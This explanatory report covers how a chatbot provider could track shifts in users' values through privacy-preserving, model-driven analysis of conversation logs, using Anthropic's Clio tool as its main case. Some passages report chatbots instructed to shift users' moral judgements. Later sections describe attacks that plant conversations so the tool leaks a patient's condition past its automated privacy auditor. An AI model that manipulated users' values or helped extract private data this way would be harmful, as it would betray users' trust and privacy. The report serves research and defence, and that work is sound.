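# Monitoring chatbots' influence on users' values with privacy-preserving analysis of conversations

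## What monitoring a chatbot's influence on values would involve

Influence monitoring means repeatedly measuring whether a chatbot is changing its users' values. It uses the conversation logs kept by the chatbot's provider, the company that runs it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. Providers have built tools in which a language model reads samples of such conversations, sorts them and counts them, so that analysts see totals and short descriptions instead of the chats themselves. So far, providers have mostly used these tools to find out what people use chatbots for and to catch misuse. Detecting slow changes in what users care about would be a different task, and would start with deciding what counts as a change in values.

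### Values, and what counts as a shift

Psychologists use the word "value" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it can mean almost any preference. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) summarises an account in which values are emotionally charged beliefs about desirable goals, which hold across situations and serve as standards for judging actions, policies and people. Each person also ranks their values, and the ranking matters most, because nearly any decision serves one value and works against another. Schwartz's theory has ten broad values arranged in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. For example, achievement is in the part of the circle concerned with one's own success, and benevolence is in the opposite part, concerned with the welfare of others, so people can pursue both but not in a single act.

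*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) gives an example of a conversation that can reveal a user's values. Someone has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner would rather stay, and they ask a chatbot what to consider. What they write will probably reveal something about how they rank advancement against commitment, whereas a request to fix a spreadsheet formula will not. Schwartz makes the related point that people are rarely aware of their values until a choice brings two of them into conflict.

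Even the job-offer chat shows only an *expressed* value, meaning what the user's words indicate is important to them, which can differ greatly from what is actually important to them. The user may write only about salary because the couple settled the other question last week, or because the user would rather not tell a machine about the relationship. A monitor that works from logs can therefore track only expressed values.

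Monitoring would look for a directional shift, which is a change in expressed values that goes the same way across many users and so moves the average. If 50,000 users come to value achievement more and another 50,000 come to value it less by the same amount, the average stays the same. A monitor based on averages would miss these changes, however strongly the chatbot had influenced each user.

Other changes can be mistaken for a shift in values. Conversations about careers increase every June as graduates look for work, even though their values haven't changed. A user who turns against a four-day working week may simply have learned something about how such schemes work out, with the same priorities as before. Schwartz separates values from attitudes on this ground, since an attitude usually concerns one object or situation and a value applies across many. As a rough check, a real shift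 towards achievement should therefore appear in conversations about family, money and friendship as well as jobs. Mood can also affect priorities, as when a tired person puts themselves first for an evening. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's broader ranking of values, which generally changes over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgement, which respond to context. A change that is gone by the next month belongs with the momentary priorities, and only repeated measurement can distinguish it from a lasting one.

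### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A chatbot has one million users. Once a month, a language model reads what each user wrote and answers yes or no to whether the user puts personal achievement ahead of obligations to others. The answer is yes for 20.0% of users at the start of the year and 20.5% a year later.

Out of a million users, the number has risen from 200,000 to 205,000. That is a net change of 5,000, or one user in every 200, and a little over 400 users a month if the change was steady. The same net change could come from 5,000 people switching and none switching back, or from 60,000 going one way and 55,000 the other.

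The example also makes the monitor's task easier than it would be in practice. Real users do not contribute equally. In one of the samples that Chatterji and colleagues drew, each person was weighted in proportion to how much they wrote. In a real month, many people would also write nothing relevant to the question.

### Why half a percentage point could matter

Even a small influence on users' values can matter when a chatbot has many users. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at an estimated 900 million, and half a percent of that is 4.5 million people. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) makes the same point with a political advertisement that 30 million people will see. A consultant can choose between two versions, and experiments have found a difference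 in persuasiveness equivalent to a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect relationship. Psychologists would traditionally dismiss an effect of that size, but the choice matters for the election.

The other reason is that small effects can add up over time. Funder and Ozer describe how the psychologist Robert Abelson calculated the correlation between a baseball player's batting skill and the result of a single turn at bat. It was about 0.056, so small that Abelson at first did not believe it. But a player bats about 550 times in a season, and over that time the same skill separates teams heading for the playoffs from teams in last place. A heavy user of a chatbot could have 550 conversations in a year or two.

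In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) describe how such influence might build on itself. A person who acts on a judgement that is not truly their own ends up in circumstances that reflect it, and makes the next decision from there. If they take a job in another city, for example, the colleagues, the hours and the distance from their partner all affect what seems important to them afterwards. Teng and colleagues also expect subtle effects to accumulate across billions of users. In their experiment, chatbots instructed to push people's moral judgements shifted those judgements for at least two weeks, while neutral chatbots did not.

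Adding up over people is the stronger of these two reasons, because it is arithmetic and holds whenever the average effect per person is real. Growth over time is a guess about psychology. Funder and Ozer themselves note that it can fail if people get used to a repeated stimulus and stop responding, or if they recover between exposures. A more recent article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, argues that Abelson's example rests on restrictive assumptions that psychological research is unlikely to meet, and that small departures from them change the long-run result a great deal. It argues that the long-run effect can even be smaller than the effect at a single moment, even without habituation. In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a chat shifted people's value priorities but the shift had largely receded by the next task,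 which gives some support to these doubts about growth over time.

If anything, this strengthens the case for monitoring, because nobody can estimate the effect of a thousand conversations by multiplying a laboratory result from one afternoon. The article recommends that anyone who cares about an effect for its long-term consequences study it over the long term.

Reading transcripts one at a time is not enough to detect a chatbot's influence on users' values. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compare a single conversation in which a user refers to depressive thoughts with a trend in such references over many conversations, and argue that the trend gives a fuller picture of the risk. They add that persuasion spread thinly across sessions is harder to detect than persuasion within one. The problem is worse in the invented example, where 205,000 users get a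 yes at the end of the year, but up to about 200,000 of them may have got one all along. A message from someone who skips a family visit to finish a project reads the same whether that person has always done such things or started in the spring. A transcript also can't show what the same person would have written had they never used the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues faced a similar problem. Privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, where users' values and actions often do not appear, so they mostly measured the *potential* for harm rather than actual harm.

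### Who holds the logs, and who may read them

A handful of companies hold the data on how people use AI, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges. Outsiders can rely on the analyses those companies choose to publish, which tend to address the companies' own questions, or on public collections of chats, which lean towards casual use.

Chatbot companies have their own reasons not to read users' conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Anthropic's analysis tool, lists several. Users confide sensitive personal and business matters. Reading chats all day is repetitive and can expose the reader to distressing material. Users send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. Companies also keep the results from the public because competitors could learn about their customers from usage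 figures.

People do read some chats. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) tells users that human reviewers, including some who work for outside service providers, read a subset of conversations. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to those providers. Anthropic bars its employees from users' conversations by default, with exceptions for users who consent when they give feedback and for designated staff who enforce its usage policy. A small number of staff involved in model training may also see chats that users have allowed Anthropic to use for improving Claude, after the company has removed the link to the user's ID, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. These exceptions exist to improve the product and enforce the rules for using it, and they do not permit researchers to read a million people's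 conversations to study their values.

Research therefore uses aggregates, which are figures or descriptions that cover a group rather than any one member of it, such as the 20.5% above. Anthropic's tool, called Clio until the company renamed it Anthropic Insights in 2026, produces them by having a language model (the judge model) answer a fixed set of questions, called facets, about every conversation in a sample. The software tallies yes/no answers and sorts open-ended answers into clusters of similar ones, for which the model writes short descriptions. Researchers see the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations to check whether, for example, a badly worded question put them in the wrong category.

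### Protecting people in the totals, and comparing totals over time

An aggregate result can still identify someone if the group is very small. The simplest defence is a minimum group size, below which the provider withholds the result. Anthropic's tool sets separate minimums for conversations and accounts. It needs both because one person could supply several hundred conversations. In OpenAI's study, the researchers worked in a restricted computing environment that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users (United Nations University, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*).

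Even statistics about large groups can reveal an individual's values. Suppose the provider in the invented example publishes exact counts, one user closes their account, and nobody else's answer changes. If the number of yes answers drops from 200,000 to 199,999, anyone who knows who left can tell how that person's values were classified. Differential privacy protects against this. The provider typically adds a little random noise to each figure, enough that the published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one record, or any one person. Protecting a person is harder than protecting a record, since each user here contributes twelve answers a year and the noise has to hide all twelve together. NIST, the US standards agency, describes differential privacy as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals in a dataset, and the US Census Bureau has used it.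 Anthropic's tool does not provide this guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to rich written descriptions, and they rely on several layers of filtering and on tests of the output.

A monitor must also choose how to compare one month with another. A repeated cross-section samples different people each time, as most opinion polls do, while a panel returns to the same people. A panel needs some way to recognise them, usually a pseudonym, a code that replaces a user's identity but links that user's records. A pseudonym such as "User 48213" contains no name or email address, but a year of linked conversations may well contain enough detail to identify the user.

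In the invented example, cross-sections would show little more than a rise from 20.0% to 20.5%, which might come entirely from ambitious newcomers, with no individual having changed. A panel would show how many people changed and in which direction. The studies that outside researchers ran on Claude data in 2026 each drew a separate random sample from its own period, so they were not panels. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes this separation as a safeguard, because an intruder gains little by matching one study against another, and commits the company to reconsidering the issue if it ever supports research that follows people over time.

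### Four tasks

A working monitor would have to do four things, and the half-point rise shows how exacting each one is.

1. Read values from text. The judge model has to recognise a ranking of values in ordinary requests for help, and to do so the same way in December as in January. If a new judge model says yes slightly more readily than the old one, that alone could produce the extra 5,000.
2. Detect the shift. Any sample varies by chance, and the monitor must be able to tell a rise from 20.0% to 20.5% from that variation.
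3. Rule out other causes. New users, a recession or a new feature that attracts job-seekers could each move the figure while the chatbot's replies had no influence on anybody's values.
4. Protect the users. Noise blurs small differences, and minimum group sizes hide small groups, where an effect might be strongest. The most direct way to find out who changed is to follow the same people for years, which requires the provider to keep the linked records that put those people at most risk.

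## How conversations are summarised and clustered without people reading them

Anthropic's tool turns a sample of conversations into group descriptions and counts in eight steps. A language model does most of the reading and writing. Tamkin and colleagues published the steps in 2024, along with most of the prompts (the written instructions for the model). Anthropic Insights, the 2026 version, uses much the same prompts.

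The job offer from the previous section can serve as an example, with some invented details. Joanne is a nurse in Leeds. A private hospital in Bristol has offered her a post that pays £9,000 more, and her partner Mark wants to stay near his mother. She sends Claude six messages. Five are about pay and promotion, and one mentions Mark.

### One conversation, step by step

Joanne's conversation first has to be selected for the **sample**. Tamkin and colleagues drew samples in two ways. The simpler way picks conversations at random, so a two-line chat is as likely to be chosen as one that lasted all day. The other picks the chatbot's replies at random and keeps one copy of each conversation they came from, which favours long conversations. A values monitor that sampled replies would therefore give extra weight to people who discuss their dilemmas at length. With either method, people who have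 more chats are more likely to be included. The paper's main sample of everyday use had one million conversations from eight days in October 2024.

Next, the judge model reads the conversation and answers the **facets**, one of which in 2024 was "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" According to the prompt, the answer should be at most two sentences in English and leave out names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses and all other proper nouns. For Joanne, the answer might be that the user wants help deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner would rather stay. This answer omits Leeds, Bristol, Mark and the hospital. It also loses the balance of what she wrote, because it gives the pay and the partner about equal weight. The clustering uses only this sentence, not the conversation itself.

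The software then converts the sentence into an **embedding**, a list of numbers that act as coordinates, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The 2024 version used a publicly available model that produces 768 numbers for each text. A summary about emigrating despite family ties would be much closer to Joanne's than one about a spreadsheet formula would.

An algorithm called **k-means** divides these points into *k* groups, where the analyst chooses *k*. It tries to make each point lie as close as possible to the centre of its own group, which means making this total as small as it can:

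$$J=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

Here *C<sub>j</sub>* is one of the groups, *x* is the embedding of a summary in that group, and *μ<sub>j</sub>* is the group's centre, the average of its embeddings. *J* is the sum of the squared distances from every embedding to its group's centre. The algorithm picks *k* starting centres at random, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until no embedding changes group.

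For example, suppose four points lie on a line at 1, 2, 9 and 10, *k* is 2, and the starting centres are 1 and 2. The first pass groups 2, 9 and 10 together, and their average is 7. The point at 2 is now closer to the centre at 1, so it joins that group. The algorithm ends with 1 and 2 in one group and 9 and 10 in the other, and *J* is 1. Poorly placed starting centres can lead to a worse grouping, so analysts often run the algorithm many times from different starts and keep the result with the lowest *J*. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), which grouped members of citizens' assemblies by their opinions, used 30 random starts.

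Clio's *k* can be many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues keep the exact values secret because people running a network of fake accounts could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

The tool then removes clusters with too few accounts or too few conversations. It keeps Joanne's cluster if enough other people asked about moving for work.

A language model **names and describes** each remaining cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, and must write a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that distinguish the first set from the second. Joanne's cluster might be named "Help decide whether to relocate for a new job".

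The model also runs a **privacy audit**, rating each name and description from 1 to 5. A 1 means the text could identify an individual or a very small group, a 2 that it could identify a particular company, school or community, and a 3 that it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. A 5 means it contains no identifying details. Tamkin and colleagues treat 3 and above as acceptable. The scale measures how identifiable a text is, not how sensitive it is. In the prompt's examples, a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5, while a request for help applying to a seafood restaurant in a named town gets a 2.

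Finally, the model arranges the clusters in a **hierarchy**, since thousands of them are too many to browse in a flat list. It proposes broader categories for batches of about 40 clusters, removes duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match their contents. It repeats this until a manageable number of top-level categories remain. Joanne's cluster might go into "Advise on career decisions", and that into "Provide personal and professional guidance".

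Much of the detail is lost as clusters are grouped into broader ones. Tamkin and colleagues give examples from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. One person asked for everyday concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Another asked how to train a language model using less of the graphics processor. These conversations started in separate clusters, one about philosophy and one about language models, but two levels up they were both in "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

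### What the analyst sees

An analyst at Anthropic sees the clusters as a map and as a tree. Clicking on one brings up its description and a breakdown by other facets, such as language or the number of messages, and shows how these changed over the period of the sample. The outside researchers who used the tool in 2026 received only the descriptions and counts. None of these research outputs lets anyone click through to Joanne's messages. Anthropic also runs a different version to enforce its rules, and a few authorised staff can link those results to accounts, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*

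Only open-ended facets go through embedding and clustering, while the software counts the answers to multiple-choice ones. If the achievement question from the example of a million users offered "yes", "no" and "not shown", Joanne's conversation would raise one of the three totals by one. Some facets, such as the number of messages, don't need a language model. Published figures are often simple shares. For example, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of conversations were about elections and voting.

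Both kinds of facet are cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations, including clustering, would cost less than 50 dollars at 2024 prices, so a provider could afford monthly measurements.

### How accurate the 2024 version was

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio when it ran on Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old models. Some of the tests required people to read conversations. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries. Half were chosen at random, and Anthropic's safety software had flagged the other half as potentially harmful. The reviewers judged 96% of all the summaries accurate, and 93% of those in the random half. Most of the inaccurate summaries were of long conversations on several topics. They left out some of the requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones.

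The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there, though many of these nearly fit. For example, a cluster about business case studies included a request to analyse a stock.

To test the whole process on conversations with known topics, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 broad topics, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On a similar set about 18 harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material and partly to overlap between the subjects.

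The test is good evidence that Clio could sort conversations by broad topic, but it was easier than real use. Claude wrote each conversation to fit an assigned topic, whereas real users drift between topics. The researchers also gave Clio the 20 correct topic names. When Clio created its own top-level categories, most were sensible, but it filed many questions about geopolitics under explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

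The results also don't extend to values. In its August 2026 guidance on interpreting clusters, Anthropic warns that the accuracy figures apply to facets about a conversation's topic and should not be cited for facets that require judging Claude's behaviour or the user's emotional state. Deciding what Joanne cares about most requires that kind of judgement, and is harder than recognising that she is writing about a job.

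Even for topics, an error rate of 6% is twelve times the half-point rise in the invented example of one million users. An analyst might still detect the rise, because errors that stay the same from month to month mostly cancel out when the analyst subtracts one month's figure from another's. Errors that change over time can hide the rise, and clustering produces many of them.

### Why clusters make a poor time series

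Suppose a provider runs the tool every January and July and wants to follow Joanne's cluster. In January, "Help decide whether to relocate for a new job" holds 1.2% of conversations. The July run lacks that cluster but has "Weigh job offers against family commitments" with 0.7% and "Plan a move to another city" with 0.8%. The second must include people moving for reasons other than work. The analyst can't tell from this whether dilemmas like Joanne's became more common.

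This can happen even if users have not changed. According to Anthropic's guidance, two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and differences in cluster size may reflect randomness in the model's output. The judge model may word Joanne's summary differently the second time, which moves it in the embedding space. *Drift Inspector* (2026), which tracks how the claims in language-technology papers change over the years, found that repeating the extraction gave the same overall rates but different sentences. K-means adds further randomness through its starting centres. *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study* (Bertrand, Mephu Nguifo and colleagues, 2025) found that a widely used version of k-means also gave inconsistent results when it ran on more than two processor threads.

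Better software would fix only some of this, because conversations don't fall into natural groups. Tamkin and colleagues describe them as a continuous spread of types, which k-means divides into neighbourhoods. If three summaries lie on a line at 0, 4 and 8 and must go into two clusters, the middle one can join either neighbour. *J* is 8 both ways, and the algorithm keeps whichever answer it reaches first. Similarly, a question about moving for work against a partner's wishes could go in a cluster about careers or one about relationships.

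Studies in other fields give a rough idea of how much clusters can change from one run to the next. The adjusted Rand index measures agreement between two clusterings, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce. *TRACE* (2026), a study of how to govern AI-assisted research, reran k-means on the same data from three other random starts and got an index of only 0.27 to 0.31 against the original. In *AgentGrad* (2026), five runs of clustering by a language model scored 0.52 on one dataset and 0.41 on another. ETO, which uses another algorithm to cluster research papers, warns in its *Documentation* that different runs will often put the same document in different clusters. Anthropic's guidance gives no such figure for its own tool, which may do better or worse.

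Using broader categories in the hierarchy should help, but perhaps not enough. When *TRACE* compared broad families of clusters, 66% to 73% of the items stayed in the same family under all but one of the alternative clusterings. More than a quarter therefore changed family even though the data were the same.

Anthropic lists other problems that would affect a trend:

- The tool merges clusters that are too small to release, so one published cluster can combine unrelated activities. Which ones it merges can differ from run to run. Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially, which would probably make later clusters coarser than earlier ones.
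- About 3% of conversations do not clearly fit the description of their cluster, the figure from the 2024 review.
- Roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations spanned several topics as of May 2026, but each goes into only one cluster. If Joanne had started by asking for help with a staff rota, her whole conversation might count as spreadsheet work.

The last of these could be especially damaging for a values monitor, since people often reveal what matters to them while asking about something else.

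Clusters are more useful for tracking trends when one set covers the whole period. For its June Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) replaced seven-day samples with continuous daily sampling and tracked groups of similar requests by day and hour. On 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. *Drift Inspector* also clustered its whole collection together, and when the researchers used a different language model to extract the claims, all 15 main trends kept the same direction.

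A values monitor could do this by reclustering its entire history after each new month. But the provider would have to keep years of old summaries, and each rerun would change the categories and the figures already reported for earlier months. The effect would also be far smaller, since a rise from 20.0% to 20.5% makes an answer 1.025 times as common, compared with eight times for tax in the rush before a deadline.

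### Fixed questions, and what they miss

Anthropic recommends using classifiers with set categories, which here means multiple-choice facets, to measure how common something is. It suggests using open-ended clusters afterwards to see what each category contains.

Yes/no questions are better than clusters for tracking trends, mainly because the answer for Joanne depends only on her conversation, the wording of the question and the judge model, while her cluster also depends on everyone else in the sample. If thousands of new users started asking about emigration, they could pull a cluster's centre towards them and leave her in a different group, even though she had written the same words. If the question and judge model stay the same, a yes in January means the same as a yes in December. An analyst can also ask several yes/no questions about each conversation, so a chat about a rota and a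 relationship counts under both.

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a series in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. Since their first report, they have sorted conversations into the same five types by how the user works with Claude. In "directive" conversations, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. These made up 27% of conversations in January 2025, 39% in August and 32% in November. Because the types are fixed, the fall after August can't be the result of a cluster splitting in two. Its cause is still uncertain, but Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have contributed. If features can move a share by several points in three months, a half-point change in values will be hard to attribute to any particular cause.

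A fixed question also can detect only what its designers thought to ask about. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio largely to discover what nobody had anticipated, and a values monitor needs some of that ability. If its questions cover only achievement and benevolence while users are becoming more attached to tradition, the monthly figures could stay flat. A yes/no answer doesn't record how strongly a user holds a value, so a user who moves from leaning slightly towards a career to caring about nothing else is counted as a yes both times.

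The list of options can also produce false answers. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a facet records the user's attitude to running. If the judge model has to give an answer for every conversation, it might label someone who asked for book recommendations as disliking running because they seem to prefer sitting still. Anthropic's remedy is to include an explicit option such as "nothing notable". In a values monitor, most conversations would probably get this label, and the analyst would have to track its share too, in case a new judge model used it less often.

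It is hard to get the wording of questions right in advance. The outside teams in Anthropic's 2026 pilot tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and Anthropic (2026) found that some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one facet from the University of Oxford team's results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted them. A one-off study loses one result this way, but researchers who found the same fault after two years of monitoring would have to choose between keeping a bad question and starting the series again.

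The sensible design probably combines the same multiple-choice questions every month with an open-ended facet about values once or twice a year. If the open-ended run found a large cluster of users who had started to talk about tradition, the provider could add a multiple-choice question about it. There would be no earlier figures for comparison, though, unless the provider still had the old conversations.

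## Do the protections hold when tested?

Anthropic designed its tool to protect users by leaving identifying details out of summaries, releasing only clusters above a minimum size, and having a model audit each description. Tests so far have had mixed results. Outside auditors who tried to identify users from clusters Anthropic had prepared for release all failed. Other researchers extracted private information by adding conversations to their own copy of the tool.

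### Hiding one person among many

Combining redaction with grouping comes close to k-anonymity, a standard the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney described in 2002. A dataset is k-anonymous if each person matches at least *k* − 1 others on every detail an outsider could use to recognise them. If *k* is 50 and Joanne's record lists "nurse, thirties, northern England", at least 49 other records match it, so anyone looking for hers has at best a 1 in 50 chance of picking it.

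K-anonymity, which requires a minimum group size, can fail even when the count is right. If all 50 people in a group have the same secret, anyone who knows that Joanne is in the group learns hers. Someone who controls 49 of the 50 accounts can also single out the remaining person. In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Ted notes that specialists have known for decades that k-anonymity is vulnerable to this kind of active attack.

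Anthropic's tool protects privacy more loosely than k-anonymity does. Under k-anonymity, a program can count the matching rows in a table to check that each person is hidden among enough others. The conversations in a cluster are only similar, and a language model writes the cluster's description. If the description includes a detail that only one person wrote, the others in the cluster don't hide that person. Nobody can prove a limit on how often this will happen, because it depends on what the model writes about conversations it hasn't yet processed.

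Tamkin and colleagues rely on several layers of protection to make up for this. If three layers each missed one leak in ten and their misses were unrelated, one leak in 1,000 would get through all three. If every layer missed the same leaks, one in ten would get through. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures might be correlated across stages, which seems plausible when related models do the summarising, describing and auditing.

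Grouping matters because redaction is weak by itself. Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, without their names. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li took 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned specific research projects, and used AI agents to link six of the interviews to published work. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They also wrote synthetic interviews based on real people, and sampled those that AI models could identify. After they masked the names of people, places and organisations, at least one model still identified 85.3% of the sample.

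An Anthropic spokesperson told Northeastern University's news site that the interviewees had agreed to take part knowing their answers would be public. The research version of Clio never releases whole transcripts, and a two-sentence description of a cluster contains far less information that someone could use to identify a person.

### Anthropic's own measurements

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained at each stage for 5,000 conversations. A model rated the text on the five-point scale from the previous section, where 1 and 2 are unacceptable. About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries got a 1 or 2. Almost all the cluster descriptions got a 5, a few got a 4, and none got a lower rating.

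At a rate of 1.5%, a run on a million conversations would produce 15,000 summaries containing private information, so privacy depends heavily on the later stages. The test on 5,000 conversations is weaker evidence about those stages than its size suggests. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as the paper's cost estimate assumes, there were only about 50 cluster descriptions to rate. Finding no leaks in 50 descriptions can't rule out a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

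The ratings also depend on the auditor's accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues tested the auditor on 1,237 cluster descriptions, after adding invented private details to about half of them, and it classified 98% correctly. This shows that it can spot the kinds of details they inserted, but not that it would notice a combination of ordinary facts that identifies someone to a neighbour.

People don't agree on what is private, either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) asked 677 people and 13 language models to rate how private various texts were. The people agreed little with each other, but the models' ratings were fairly close to the average human rating. An automated auditor may therefore judge fairly well what most people would mind and still approve a description that Joanne would object to.

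None of these figures applies to the version of Clio that Anthropic uses to enforce its rules, which skips both the minimum group sizes and the cluster audit.

### Planting secrets and looking for them

A more direct test is to plant known secrets in the conversations and check whether the analysis reveals them. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) generated 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics and planted "canaries", such as made-up email addresses and phone numbers, in many of them. Software grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and summarised each by quoting examples from it. Canaries appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them (96.2%).

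Only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries appeared in the summaries, because each summary quoted little. Most people in such a system would be safe, but nearly every cluster would expose someone.

Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and removed anything that looked like an identifier. No canaries got through, but the removal patterns covered canary-like strings as well as emails and phone numbers, which makes the result less reassuring. Mehta also applied both defences at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The test counted only exact copies, so it would have missed a paraphrase that identified someone.

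Anthropic's tool has a model write new descriptions and doesn't quote users, so the 96.2% figure is weak evidence about it. The defence also reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. That loss is more relevant to a values monitor, which would lose small groups in the same way.

### The threat model and the outside audit

When Anthropic opened its tool to outside research teams in 2026, it also wrote a threat model, a statement of what it wants to prevent and what kind of attacker it expects. Anthropic lists four harms:

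- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude, or to something they discussed with it, such as a bankruptcy
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, even if the data never states it
- learning something about the members of a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation
- linking an identifiable organisation to something it has not made public, such as a product plan.

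Anthropic judges whether a release is anonymous using three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026). No combination of details may be unique to one person, nobody should be able to match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere, and the data should not support specific conclusions about an individual.

The attacker is what the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) calls a "motivated intruder", a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any public resource to do it. Anthropic assumes that this intruder also has the best available AI models and knows the tool's prompts and the study's questions once the results are out. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the law allows some risk of identification, as long as it is "sufficiently remote".

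An attack can succeed without identifying any individual, for example by narrowing a cluster to twenty real people. Anthropic would worry much less about this for a cluster on swimming than for one on ending a relationship. Data on values would often be sensitive, since it can touch on religion, politics and family.

The threat model also covers counts that the tool withholds but a reader can work out. In Anthropic's example, a cluster has 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The remaining conversation must be "high", even though the tool suppressed that category for being too small. Anthropic treats this as a harm only if it leads to one of the four above. The problem would arise constantly in values monitoring, because the shares of "yes", "no" and "not shown" answers to a question always add up to 100%. Withholding a second category would prevent the subtraction,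 but readers would lose another figure.

Anthropic gave the threat model and the clusters from the three outside studies to a team at Imperial College London. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with the offer of more, to identify users or otherwise violate the threat model. They identified nobody and found no violation.

They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the cluster's description kept phrases distinctive to that software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a violation, since it revealed nothing about any identifiable person or organisation. But it shows that wording can pass from conversations into a description when many people's chats contain the same text. Besides raising the minimum group sizes, Anthropic plans to change how the tool writes descriptions and to do its own tests of future releases using the team's linking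 method.

The audit is good evidence that a capable person can't easily identify users by reading these clusters. The studies drew on roughly 750,000 conversations, and the auditors had the motive and the tools to identify the users. But they were examining finished results, after Anthropic's staff had reviewed each cluster by hand, and they couldn't influence what went into the analysis.

### An attacker who takes part

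In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested that possibility. They ran a local copy of Clio on real chats from the public WildChat collection and synthetic medical chats. They also planted conversations designed to make Clio reveal a particular patient's condition. The attacker already knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom. The attack exposed the condition in up to 65% of cases. A language model guessing from the same facts, without Clio's output, was right in 22%.

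The rate depended heavily on the models and the amount of data. With Claude models (Haiku 3 and Sonnet 4.5, both now old), the highest rate was 39%, on samples of about 1,000 chats. The researchers also tested a cautious attacker who knew five symptoms and guessed only when the output made the answer clear. With the Claude models, this attacker exposed 26% of patients in samples of 1,000 chats, 8% in samples of 10,000 and 2% in samples of 100,000. The guesses were always correct, so the few patients exposed in the largest sample had no protection.

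Across all the models, the cautious attacker extracted a condition from 163 clusters, and the automated auditor flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy rating, often on the grounds that the description contained no names and that age and gender are common information. The auditor rates each description without access to what the attacker has already found out about the patient. Anthropic's 98% figure could not reveal this weakness.

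The attack was still easier in the experiment than it would be in reality in one way, because the patient's chat was always in the data, while a real study takes a random sample. If the study sampled one conversation in 100, a 2% success rate would become 0.02% for any given target.

### Is planting practical?

Anthropic says the attack is possible but the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the dates or the researchers' questions. Claude's traffic is so large that a random sample would probably miss most of the planted conversations, and the rest would have to end up in the right cluster and get past automated and human review. Anthropic also thinks a dishonest outside researcher could do little, because researchers never run the tool themselves and Anthropic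 first tests their questions on WildChat.

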